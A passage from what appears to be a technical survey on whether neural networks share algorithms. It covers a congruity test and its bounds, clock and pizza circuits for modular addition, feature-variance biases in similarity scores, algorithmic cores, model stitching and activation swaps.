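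Even with half-counts, C against C plus extra parts scores 0.75, so the original problem remains. The problem is likely to arise when the variants of one model are close together and those of the other are spread around them. This could easily happen when someone compares a small model with a large one that has many more unused heads, and researchers would need that comparison to reuse an analysis of the small model. Sun and Toneva report only the combined score for GPT-2 and Pythia. Future tests should report p₁ and p₂ separately, along with the distances within each model and between them.

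### What Main Result 3 proves

Sun and Toneva's third theorem relates the test to interpretive equivalence and compression. Let p be the probability that a comparison from the first model's side scores 1, and let κ₁ be the compression of the first interpretation. The version in their appendix is

p ≥ 1 − inf over ε > 0 of ( P[d_repr(R₁, R₁′) > κ₁ + ε] + P[d_repr(R₁, R₂) < d_interp − ε] ).

The idea is sensible. If variants of the first model are rarely much further apart than κ₁, and variants of different models are rarely much closer than d_interp, then the variants of the first model should nearly always be the closer pair. But ε can be arbitrarily large in the formula. As ε grows, the first probability falls to zero, and the second is zero once ε exceeds d_interp, because distances can't be negative. The infimum is therefore zero, and the theorem gives p ≥ 1 for every pair of models. This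 can't be right, because p is 0.5 for identical sets without ties. The version in the main text applies the infimum only to the first probability, which leaves ε undefined in the second.

The proof needs an upper limit on ε. From d_repr(R₁, R₁′) ≤ κ₁ + ε and d_repr(R₁, R₂) ≥ d_interp − ε, we can conclude that the first distance is no larger than the second only if κ₁ + ε ≤ d_interp − ε. This means that

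ε ≤ (d_interp − κ₁) / 2.

Both probabilities fall or stay the same as ε grows, so the best choice is the largest one allowed. The two thresholds then meet at the midpoint m = (κ₁ + d_interp)/2, and the corrected theorem is

p ≥ 1 − P[d_repr(R₁, R₁′) > m] − P[d_repr(R₁, R₂) < m].

In the earlier example of points on a line, interpretation 1 has implementations at 0 and 1, and interpretation 2 has them at 0 and 3. If the points are equally likely and representations have the same distances as circuits, then κ₁ = 1 and d_interp = 2, so m = 1.5. No two implementations of interpretation 1 are more than 1.5 apart, but half of the pairs from different interpretations are closer than that. The corrected bound is p₁ ≥ 0.5, and the true value is 0.875 if ties count as 1. In the other direction, the compression is 3, which is larger than d_interp, so no positive ε is small enough and the theorem doesn't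 apply.

The corrected argument also works for any other threshold m, including one chosen without knowing κ₁ or d_interp. We can therefore conclude from it that p is high if some threshold separates the two kinds of distance, but we can conclude very little about interpretations. A single unusual implementation can also make d_interp so large that nearly every pair from different interpretations falls below the midpoint. The bound is then useless, even if the test separates the two sets well.

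A corollary extends the theorem to congruity. Let f be the sum of the probabilities from both directions. According to the corollary, congruity lies between 2 − f and f if f is at least 1. The upper limit adds nothing in that case, because congruity can never exceed 1. It is useful when f < 1, where the corrected argument shows that congruity is at most f. Clearly separated sets must therefore have a low score, but this does not establish that a high score implies equivalence, which someone would need to apply an analysis of one model to another.

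Sun and Toneva don't discuss the missing limit on ε or the perfect score for different sets. Both are deductions from the definitions and proofs in the preprint, and anyone relying on them should first check the full version in the conference proceedings.

### How many variants are enough

A short run of the test is very noisy. If two sets are identical, we can treat the 20 comparisons in a ten-round run as coin flips. The number of 1s is rarely exactly ten, and any deviation in either direction lowers the score, so congruity averages about 0.82 although its true value is 1. A score of 0.73 or 0.92 from ten rounds would therefore be compatible with a perfect match.

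Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, guarantees that about 740 rounds are enough to estimate congruity to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, though fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantee assumes that each round uses new variants, so pairing the same ten copies in different ways provides less information.

Sun and Toneva give a separate bound for estimating compression, the largest distance between any two implementations. They cover the set of implementations with C balls of radius ε/2, where everything in a ball is within that distance of its centre. If at least one sampled variant falls in every ball, the largest distance in the sample can't be much smaller than the true one. Let p_min be the probability of the least likely ball and δ the acceptable risk of missing a ball. The number of variants needed is

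m ≥ (ln C − ln δ) / p_min.

With 100 balls, a risk of 5% and a smallest probability of 0.01, this comes to (4.61 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 760 interventions. The estimate could then be up to 2ε too low, rather than at most ε as Sun and Toneva state, because two circuits in the same ball can be ε apart and this can happen at both ends of the largest distance.

The number of interventions required grows quickly with the number of ways implementations can vary. Suppose we need ten balls to cover the variation in one unused component, and the components vary independently. Covering three components then takes 1,000 balls. If the balls don't overlap, the least likely one has a probability of at most 0.001, and we need at least 9,900 interventions. With ten components, we would need more than 200 billion interventions.

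An assessor usually doesn't know p_min either, because it depends on how the interventions sample the set of implementations. If the interventions can never reach some of the balls, p_min is zero and no number of variants is enough. This happens with patched copies of GPT-2 if the set also includes networks that someone could have trained independently.

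## Mistaken matches and mistaken mismatches in trained networks

Training might never produce networks like P, Q and R, whose weights were chosen for illustration, but similarity scores also mislead in networks that learned their weights from data. The most closely studied example is modular addition, in which the network is given two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and must return the remainder when a+b is divided by 59.

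### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers on this task. One was a standard transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it always gave both numbers equal weight. Both networks learned to place the 59 numbers around a circle:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency, so each step from one number to the next covers k/59 of a full turn. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies and adds up their contributions to the output.

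The clock algorithm adds the two angles, just as 10 o'clock plus 3 hours makes 1 o'clock. It computes (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)) and gives each candidate answer c the score

cos w(a+b−c),

which is highest when c is the right answer. Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(x+y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y. Attention can multiply, since it scales one token's vector by a weight that depends on another token.

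The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a midpoint inside the circle:

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8 o'clock. Both pairs have the sum 4 modulo 12, and the two midpoints are on the same line through the centre. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, and it can do this by doubling the angle: 2 becomes 4, and 8 becomes 16, which is also 4. Doubling needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and an MLP can compute absolute values easily. The resulting score is

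|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

The first factor makes the algorithm weak when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is then near the centre, so the score is close to zero for every answer. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10.

### The measurements that separated them

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measurements. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to a's vector affects a score in the same way as the same change to b's vector. In a pizza it does, because only the sum of the vectors matters. In a clock, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a−b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is low for a pizza because the score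 depends on that difference.

| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Verdict | Pizza | Clock |

They also kept one circle at a time and discarded the rest of the embedding. With a single circle, the constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate and always failed at certain values of a−b. The standard network's accuracy didn't depend on a−b. For each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores. The clock formula still explained about 75%, so someone who tried only that formula might have accepted it.

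Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes and found a fairly sharp change from pizzas to clocks. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks. Some networks fitted neither description, though. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was even lower in deeper ones.

### What a similarity score would report

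We can calculate from the formulas how similar an ideal clock and an ideal pizza would look if each had one circle. The scores below are linear CKA over all pairs of inputs. The last column compares two clocks with different frequencies.

| Stage | Clock and pizza, same frequency | Two clocks, frequencies 17 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of a and b | 1 | 0 |
| After combining a and b | 0 | 0 |
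| Just before the output scores | 0.81 | 0 |

The first column contains a mistaken match. Comparing only the embeddings would show perfect agreement, because the two algorithms differ only in the steps that follow. The score of 0.81 at the end is also high, since both networks must compute something close to the angle of the sum.

The second column shows a mistaken mismatch. Both networks run the clock algorithm and give the right answer every time, but waves with different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers. Linear regression and CCA would also give 0. Real networks have several circles, so two networks may share a frequency by chance. If two clocks each had three equally strong circles and shared one frequency, their CKA would be 1/3.

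The mismatch disappears if we relabel the inputs. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant doesn't change the rules of addition modulo 59. With frequency 17, the numbers 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on are neighbours on the circle, because 17 × 7 is 1 more than a multiple of 59. With frequency 3, the neighbours are 0, 20, 40, 1 and so on. If we pair the first network's activations on the inputs (7s, 7t) with the second network's on (20s, 20t), for all s and t, the two clocks match perfectly. A network with several circles needs a separate relabelling for each frequency.

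Ordinary similarity measures pair one network's activations on an input with the other's on the same input, so they can't find such a match. Sun and Toneva's congruity test has the same limitation. Variants made by patching unused components would keep their own network's frequencies, so two clocks with different frequencies would probably have a congruity near 0.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a related mistake with modular multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that transformers trained on multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, while those trained on addition used only a few. The paper attributes this apparent difference in algorithm to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers.

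Modulo a prime, every non-zero number is a power of a single fixed number, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from exponent 0. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3. The sum is 5, which is the exponent of the number 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. A wave with a single frequency over the exponents becomes a mix of frequencies when we list the numbers in their usual order.

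### The case for one algorithm

Two papers from 2025 dispute whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms at all. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They found that nearly every first-layer neuron receives an input of the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

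where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. They call this a simple neuron. When they replaced first-layer neurons with the best-fitting neurons of this kind, and later ones with slightly more complicated waves, most networks kept their accuracy, including the supposed clocks.

McCracken and colleagues see all these networks as versions of one plan, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. A neuron can respond to what they call an approximate coset, a group of answers that are close together on its circle. It can't pick out an exact remainder class modulo 59, because 59 is prime. Circles with different frequencies group the answers differently, so adding their contributions singles out one answer.

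They also prove that this takes few frequencies. For a modulus of 59, five frequencies drawn at random have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.5 ahead of every other, on a scale where the top score is 5. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a more specific claim, about the shape that the activations form. If each simple neuron has equal shifts, its input is

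(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ.

All the neurons with that frequency then depend on the same two quantities, twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so the inputs form a disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons depend on four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A clock should produce a circle instead of a disc or a torus.

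They downloaded a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the inputs to the first layer of MLP neurons for one frequency in each. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the inputs formed a disc. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a was close to b, which was supposed to identify a pizza network.

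To check that this wasn't peculiar to two networks, they compared the shifts of neurons across 703 trained models. The distributions for standard and constant attention were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart in maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero for identical distributions. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus, and its distribution was at least 0.17 away from either. They also counted holes in the shapes, since a disc has none and a circle has one. The two kinds of transformer had nearly the same counts at every layer.

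### The case for two

The appendix to the same paper contains some of the best evidence on the other side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity for many networks, using every combination of a, b and c. The two kinds of transformer were 0.775 apart on this measure, a difference labelled very strong in the paper's table. Distance irrelevance separated them much less, at 0.21. The two groups overlapped on both measures, so neither measure could classify every network, but this overlap doesn't make the groups the same.

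They also found that a few first-layer neurons in the standard transformers contain a second term, which depends on the sum a+b as a clock would. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak source of multiplication. Their theorem rules out the clock only if all neurons are simple, so it can't be used to determine whether this extra term matters. The figure of 99% of the variance can't settle this either, since a network can depend on a quantity that accounts for very little of the variance.

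The replacement experiment by McCracken and colleagues is better evidence that the extra term is dispensable, because it tests the network without that term. But accuracy is a coarse test. The clock and pizza algorithms can both be right on every input, so replacing one with the other may not reduce accuracy. Measuring gradient symmetricity again after the replacement would be more informative.

Another difficulty is that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group the networks by architecture, whereas Zhong and colleagues classified each network by its measurements, and the outcome depended on width as well as attention. The networks with standard attention varied widely in gradient symmetricity, so some may have been pizzas by the original criteria. A fairer test would select the networks that score most like clocks and check whether those also form discs.

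The two sets of findings are compatible because the shape of the activations describes the values that occur on the 59 × 59 possible inputs, while the gradients describe what would happen if someone nudged an embedding to a value that isn't the embedding of any number. Like P and Q, two networks can have activations with the same shape but different gradients.

### The verdict at each level

Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm therefore depends on the level of description:

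| What has to be the same | Verdict on standard and constant attention |
|---|---|
| The answers | The same |
| The general plan of combining votes from several frequencies | The same |
| The shape of the inputs to the first MLP layer | Nearly the same |
| The response to small changes in the embeddings | Different on average, with some overlap |
| The operation that combines a and b in the ideal formulas | Different |

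McCracken and colleagues define a model's algorithm as the strategy of the whole network, whereas the earlier papers used the word for what a circuit does at one frequency. They compare this strategy to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer uses a linked list or a queue. Under their definition, models with different mechanisms can share an algorithm.

Such a general description excludes very little. An approximate coset can be any run of neighbouring answers on a circle, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. The claim of universality therefore rests mostly on the finding that the neurons are sinusoidal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are also too lenient when they treat the torus and the disc as the same kind of shape because a linear map turns the torus into the disc. No linear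 map turns the disc into the torus, and predicting an ideal torus from an ideal disc gives an R² of only 0.5.

The disc in the released clock seems to be a serious problem for the original account, since a pure clock should not have one. But the evidence doesn't justify treating the two networks as interchangeable for every purpose. The new account also hasn't replaced the original one, as *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still describes the standard transformer as running the clock algorithm.

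### Features that take up most of the variance

A network trained on modular addition has only one thing to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to compute several things at once and measured how much of the activations each one took up (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024).

The simplest network was a four-layer MLP with 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were irrelevant. After training, the network got both outputs right on every test example.

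They then looked at the last hidden layer, from which the network computes both answers in the same way. For each feature, they used regression to predict the activations from the feature's value, and took the R² as the feature's share of the variance. The easy feature accounted for more than 50% and the hard feature for about 5%, according to the figures in a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the activations form two well-separated clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature is barely visible.

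The network still uses the hard feature despite its low share. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between activations with the feature present and absent, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer for the hard feature, and only extremely large changes affected its answer for the easy one. Flipping the answer for the easy feature in the same way took larger changes.

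Two causes explain most of the gap. One is the order of learning, since networks usually learn simple features first. Training on the hard feature before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways that produce different activations. To allow for this, the researchers measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs, instead of only by whether their sum was odd. This change alone had little effect on the gap, but the gap disappeared when they also trained the hard feature first.

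How much variance a feature accounts for also depends on factors that have even less to do with what a network computes. A feature present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers that reported several features in sequence, the earlier ones usually accounted for more variance in the decoder, the part that produces the output.

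The bias sometimes favours a harder feature. In image networks trained to report colour, shape and texture, colour was the easiest feature to learn. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but those with residual connections favoured shape. In the small MLP, combining one common optimiser with moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. An assessor therefore can't correct for the bias with a fixed rule.

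### How the bias distorts comparisons

Lampinen and colleagues show the effect on RSA. They trained networks to compute an easy feature, a hard feature, or both, with five networks of each kind. The networks that computed both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other.

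In a second comparison, networks learned either several easy features or several hard ones from the same inputs. The hard-feature networks were less similar to one another than to the easy-feature networks, which couldn't do the hard tasks at all. Using similarity to rank the pairs by shared computation would have put them in backwards order.

As we saw earlier, CKA can be close to 1 when two layers share only their strongest unit. It can also be close to 0 when two networks share a computation, because a strong feature that differs can outweigh a weak one that matches. Suppose each network has only two directions of variance, with a variance of 50 for an easy feature and 5 for a hard one, roughly the proportions in the experiment. If the networks compute the same hard feature but unrelated easy ones, CKA is 0.01.

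If we know the easy features, we can subtract them from both sets of activations, and CKA then rises to 1. Subtracting an easy feature that two networks share also reveals a hard feature that only one of them computes. But nobody has a complete list of the features to subtract in a language model.

Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases with cosine similarity and expect soft matching to have them too, because it also relies on correlations between units. Ignoring variance altogether would give noise as much weight as signal. In the small MLP, at most two directions in the last hidden layer can affect the two outputs.

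Modular addition provides an example of such idle structure. Besides its three main circles, the constant-attention network's embedding had three extra ones, which Zhong and colleagues think it developed early in training to handle pairs on opposite sides of the main circles. The main circles alone could reach an accuracy of 99.7%, and the extra ones alone only 16.7%. A comparison of embeddings would count all six circles, even though the network hardly used three of them by the end of training.

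Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the activations reveal almost nothing. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate value looks meaningless to anyone without the key. If two computers ran the same program with different keys, their intermediate values would not match on any simple measure. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason trained networks tend to have more readable activations.

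### What representational analysis is still good for

Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should stop comparing representations. The network does use the easy features that such analyses find. Networks trained on both features look like networks trained on only the easy one because both compute the easy feature. A feature's variance also affects how large a disturbance must be to change the output and what the network learns later.

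They doubt that this kind of analysis can lead to a complete understanding. Strong signals are easier to find and often easier to interpret, so a whole field may study those and neglect weaker ones that matter just as much. They recommend first describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible, so that it is obvious when the features found so far can't account for some of it. In the small MLP, for example, anyone who knew that the network had two outputs would notice that the two large clusters explain only one.

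It is unclear why separately trained systems so often have similar representations. The easiest features may simply dominate in all of them. A more optimistic explanation is that efficient computation, the demands of the task and the learning process leave few workable representations. Either explanation could account for a high similarity score between two language models. An assessor can reduce this uncertainty by checking how much of the score remains after removing the simplest shared features, such as the identity and position of the current token.

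### A diagnostic list

| Error | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The networks share inputs but combine them differently | The score is high at the embeddings and drops in later layers | Compare every stage, and measure how the outputs respond to small changes in each input |
| The networks run the same algorithm on relabelled inputs | The score is near zero, though both networks are accurate and their neurons have similar response curves | Relabel the inputs in ways that preserve the task, then compare again |
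| The analyst lists the inputs in an unhelpful order | One network seems to use a few frequencies and the other nearly all of them | Look for an order that simplifies the second network, such as the order of exponents for multiplication |
| A strong shared feature hides a missing computation | The score is just as high against a network trained only on the easy part of the task | Subtract the shared feature from both networks and recompute the score |
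| Strong unrelated features, or different ways of computing a hard feature, hide a shared computation | Networks trained on the same task from different random starts also score low | Use those networks as the baseline, and measure each known feature separately |
| The match is in structure that the networks don't use | The score barely changes when the comparison leaves out the parts that produce the answer | Remove the matching part and see whether accuracy falls |
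| The analysts use different levels of description | They accept each other's measurements but disagree about whether the algorithm is the same | State what has to match, and which changes to the network count, before comparing |

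## Confirming a match with interventions and weights

Two networks' representations can share structure that neither network uses. To rule this out, an assessor has to go beyond recording activations and change them, move them from one network into the other, or compare the networks' weights.

### Finding the directions a network uses

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for a small set of directions in a layer's activations that a network needs for a task and that are enough for it on their own. Schiffman calls this an algorithmic core and extracts it in four steps:

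1. Run the network on many inputs and store the layer's activations, minus their average, in a table H with one row per input.
2. For each input, calculate how much each relevant output would change if each activation changed slightly. Stack these derivatives in a second table, J.
3. Factor the product HJᵀ with a singular value decomposition, HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ. The leading columns of U are patterns across the inputs that combine large variation in the activations with a large effect on the outputs.
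4. Keep the first r columns of U and turn them back into directions in the layer by calculating HᵀUᵣ.

Ablation then tests the core. The core is sufficient if the network still does the task when the researcher keeps only the part of the activations that lies in the core. It is necessary if performance falls to about chance when the researcher removes that part.

The simplest experiment uses four tokens arranged in a ring. At each step the token stays the same with probability 0.75 or moves on to the next one with probability 0.25, so no model can be right more than 75% of the time. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers of width 64 on such sequences, from different random starts. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each model had a three-dimensional core:

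| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the whole model | 0.748 in all three |
| Accuracy with only the core | 0.748 in all three |
| Accuracy without the core | 0.24 to 0.26 (chance is 0.25) |
| Angles between the cores of different models | 76° to 89° |
| Canonical correlations between cores | 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96 |

The cores lie in nearly perpendicular directions, as would be expected if each model's directions were random. Yet a linear map turns any core almost exactly into any other.

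Schiffman also used twelve models to check how high the correlations would be without a core. The first two canonical correlations between random three-dimensional subspaces of different models were already 0.89 and 0.65. Only the third separated real cores (0.95) from random subspaces (0.16) and untrained models (0.45). Schiffman then ran CCA on the models' complete activations and kept the three directions that matched best. Those directions were neither sufficient nor necessary, so the activations matched best along directions the models didn't need.

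### Why the same core can hide different circuits

Schiffman also fitted a linear operator that predicts a core's next state from its current one. In every model, the operator's eigenvalues, which describe how the state moves, were 0.75 ± 0.25i and about 0.5, very close to the chain's. Schiffman takes this as a sign that the models encode the chain's dynamics.

The match between the models' cores is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. The chain has no memory, so the best prediction depends only on the current token, and three numbers are enough to record which of the four tokens that is. If the core records nothing else, the fitted operator must have the chain's eigenvalues, because the sequences determine how one token follows another. One model could carry the current token forward in the residual stream and another could fetch it with an attention head, and their cores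 would look the same.

More generally, if a task has one output that is linear in the layer, the core is the direction given by each unit's covariance with the output. P and Q therefore have the same core, and keeping or removing it has the same effect on both outputs.

Modular addition has a similar problem. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53, averaged the core's state over all inputs with the same answer, and fitted an operator that moves from each answer to the next. The operator was a set of rotations. But the clock and pizza algorithms both end with waves in a+b, so both should produce rotations.

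The size of a core also depends on how long training lasts. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number the researcher had to remove to make the network fail at it kept rising. Two networks running the same algorithm could therefore have cores of very different sizes. Long training might also remove the false mismatch between networks whose clocks use different frequencies, since networks that use every frequency share them all.

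### Cores in language models

Schiffman then tested six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. The first task was subject–verb agreement, as in "The key next to the cabinets is". The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model favours a plural verb more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model whose preference is always reversed gets 0.

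In every model, the core was a single direction in a late layer. Keeping only that direction gave an AUC of at least 0.91, and removing it gave 0.10 to 0.24. The score after removal is probably below chance because the other noun, "cabinets", still influences the verb. Flipping the direction reversed the models' preference between singular and plural verbs, with an AUC below 0.10. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families.

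This is good evidence that the models use the direction. But the direction lies within the last eighth of the layers in every model, close to an output that has only two sensible values. Most circuits that choose between "is" and "are" will have a similar direction there.

Indirect-object identification is a better test because it takes several steps. A core extracted only at the last token was sufficient but not necessary, because the AUC was still 0.80 or higher without it. Schiffman therefore extracted one core at the repeated name and another at the last token. On new sentences and names, keeping only these two cores left the AUC above 0.99, and reversing either one made the models choose the wrong name. Removing both lowered the AUC to between 0.53 and 0.69. Each pair had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, at most 4.8% of a layer's width.

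Schiffman used ordinary activations to fit a linear operator from the name core to the last-token core, then tested it on an intervention. When Schiffman replaced the name core with its value from a sentence in which the other name repeats, the operator predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change at the last token. A model's own operator predicted 77% of the change on average, compared with 60% for an operator fitted to another model.

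This is stronger evidence of a shared step than any activation score, but it is not conclusive. Borrowing an operator requires linear maps between the two models' cores, and Schiffman fitted those maps to ordinary activations too. If the two cores hold linearly related information at both positions, the borrowed operator will resemble the model's own, regardless of which heads move the information.

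Pythia would be a useful test because its circuit for this task differs from GPT-2's. If operators carried over from GPT-2 to Pythia just as well, they would be too coarse to detect that difference.

Schiffman acknowledges that the terms necessity, sufficiency and control can't fully describe a mechanism. A core can pass both ablation tests even if some of its dimensions don't matter, or if the altered activations are unlike any that the network normally produces.

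Breaking a task by removing a core also doesn't show that the core is specific to that task, because removing something the network needs for every task would have the same effect. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use a stricter standard from neuroscience called double dissociation. Removing one subspace must damage task A and spare task B, and removing another must do the reverse.

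They tried this on recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks, and scored how cleanly two unrelated tasks could be separated. In networks with the tanh activation function, the score was 0.00 when each subspace had to consist of whole neurons, 0.37 when rotations were allowed, and 0.47 when any well-behaved linear map was allowed. Which alignments are permitted therefore affects ablation results as well as interpretations. An assessor comparing two transformers should also check that removing the core leaves some unrelated task intact.

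### Why a working stitch proves little

Model stitching, which Almudévar and Ortega used, connects the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. Researchers train only the map between them, called the stitch. Many researchers have concluded that two networks represent similar information when the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver alone.

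*Model Stitching* (Hernandez et al., 2022) reported an early sign of a problem with stitching. Small image networks reached unexpectedly high accuracy even when the stitch connected a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, then built cases in which the information was certainly different. They trained a receiver to recognise greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy. The sender had learned only to name the colours of plain patches. They assigned one digit label to each colour, then trained and tested the stitch on these patches. The combined network was 100% accurate, although none of the patches contained a digit.

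They even stitched random vectors into a digit classifier with full success, using no sender network. They generated one vector for each of the ten classes and added noise to produce 6,000 examples of each. In other experiments, they stitched a network trained on birdsong recordings into one trained on photographs.

The reason is easiest to see when the stitch can be any linear map. Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters, one per class, with linearly independent centres. A linear map can send those centres to any ten targets, so training only has to find, for each class, an activation that makes the receiver give the right answer. The stitch then works like a lookup table with ten entries, and the test doesn't depend on how the sender formed the clusters or on the receiver's early layers.

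A failed stitch isn't decisive either, since training may simply have missed a map that works.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the fault to the standard stitching method. It says the method does not detect which changes to the input each network ignores, such as changes in shape for a colour classifier or in colour for a digit classifier.

The result also depends on what the stitch is trained to reproduce. Training it on correct labels or on a model's output probabilities can make the test too lenient, because the stitch can exploit quirks in the receiver's decision rule. Training it to reproduce the receiver's activations at the cut can make the test too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect later layers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes an intermediate target, the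 receiver's activations at every layer from the cut to the one before the output.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) defends the stricter option, matching activations directly, as a compromise between structural and purely functional measures. It cites benchmarks in which measures such as CKA missed changes that badly damaged performance and reacted to changes that didn't affect it.

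These replies make it harder for the stitch to solve the task by itself. They still test only whether the receiver can continue from the sender's activations, so two senders could compute the same activations in different ways and both pass. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching, so a successful stitch is not independent of a high similarity score. The paper also suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control, to see how much of the task the stitch learns by itself.

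### Swapping part of the activations

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only part of the receiver's activations and requires the exchange to work in both directions. The method learns one rotation per model, with an overall scale, that gathers the information relevant to behaviour into the first few coordinates. To move that information from model 2 into model 1, it computes

h_new = W₁⁻¹ [ (I − S) W₁h₁ + S W₂h₂ ].

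Here h₁ and h₂ are the two models' activations on different inputs, W₁ and W₂ are the scaled rotations, and S keeps the first few coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Model 1 then continues from h_new, and the swap succeeds if the model gives the output that the transferred information should produce. Grant trains the rotations on swaps within each model as well as between them, and reports the lowest accuracy among the swap directions.

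These requirements rule out two things that a stitch can do. A stitch can use directions that don't affect the sender's own behaviour. It also overwrites everything in the receiver, so it needs only one working activation per answer, whereas the part transferred in a swap has to work alongside whatever else is in the receiver.

Swaps and stitches gave different results in networks trained to count, which read up to 20 tokens and must then produce the same number of response tokens. For two recurrent networks trained from different random starts, swaps needed about four dimensions to work well, while a stitch was almost perfect with two.

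Grant also compared the recurrent networks with two-layer transformers on this task. Their hidden states were fairly similar by CKA and RSA, but swaps mostly failed because the networks count differently, as earlier work had shown. The recurrent network keeps a running count in its hidden state, whereas the transformer recomputes the count at each step from the tokens in its context. Replacing the transformer's hidden state at one position therefore doesn't change the count it uses later. An assessor should worry most about mistaken matches like this one, where both networks have learned the task almost perfectly.

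Similarity scores could also be too low. RSA gave low scores to the input embeddings of networks that differed only in their random start, although swaps between them worked well. The low scores came partly from using rank correlation, and they rose to near the maximum with Pearson correlation.

A swap that transfers everything relevant to behaviour at once can miss a difference in the intermediate steps. P and Q would pass such a swap perfectly, because each network's complete sum can replace the other's. To tell them apart, the assessor has to swap a single intermediate quantity, such as a+b, and restrict alignments to whole units.

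Grant's method can also swap a single variable, if given a causal model that specifies what should happen after the swap. Recurrent networks that had learned to count, to count modulo 4, or to round the count to a multiple of 3 each fitted a causal model with one number variable. But that variable transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks than within each network, so the same interpretation can fit networks that encode its variable differently.

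The only large models in the study were versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Grant had fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Swaps worked better between two toxic versions than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but the non-toxic versions showed no significant difference. All the versions started from the same weights, so they are much easier to align than language models from two different families.

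Grant accepts that a swap can transfer irrelevant activity along with the variable. Limiting the swap to a few dimensions helps, and restricting alignments to rotations prevents the lookup tables that unrestricted alignments allow.

### Comparing the weights

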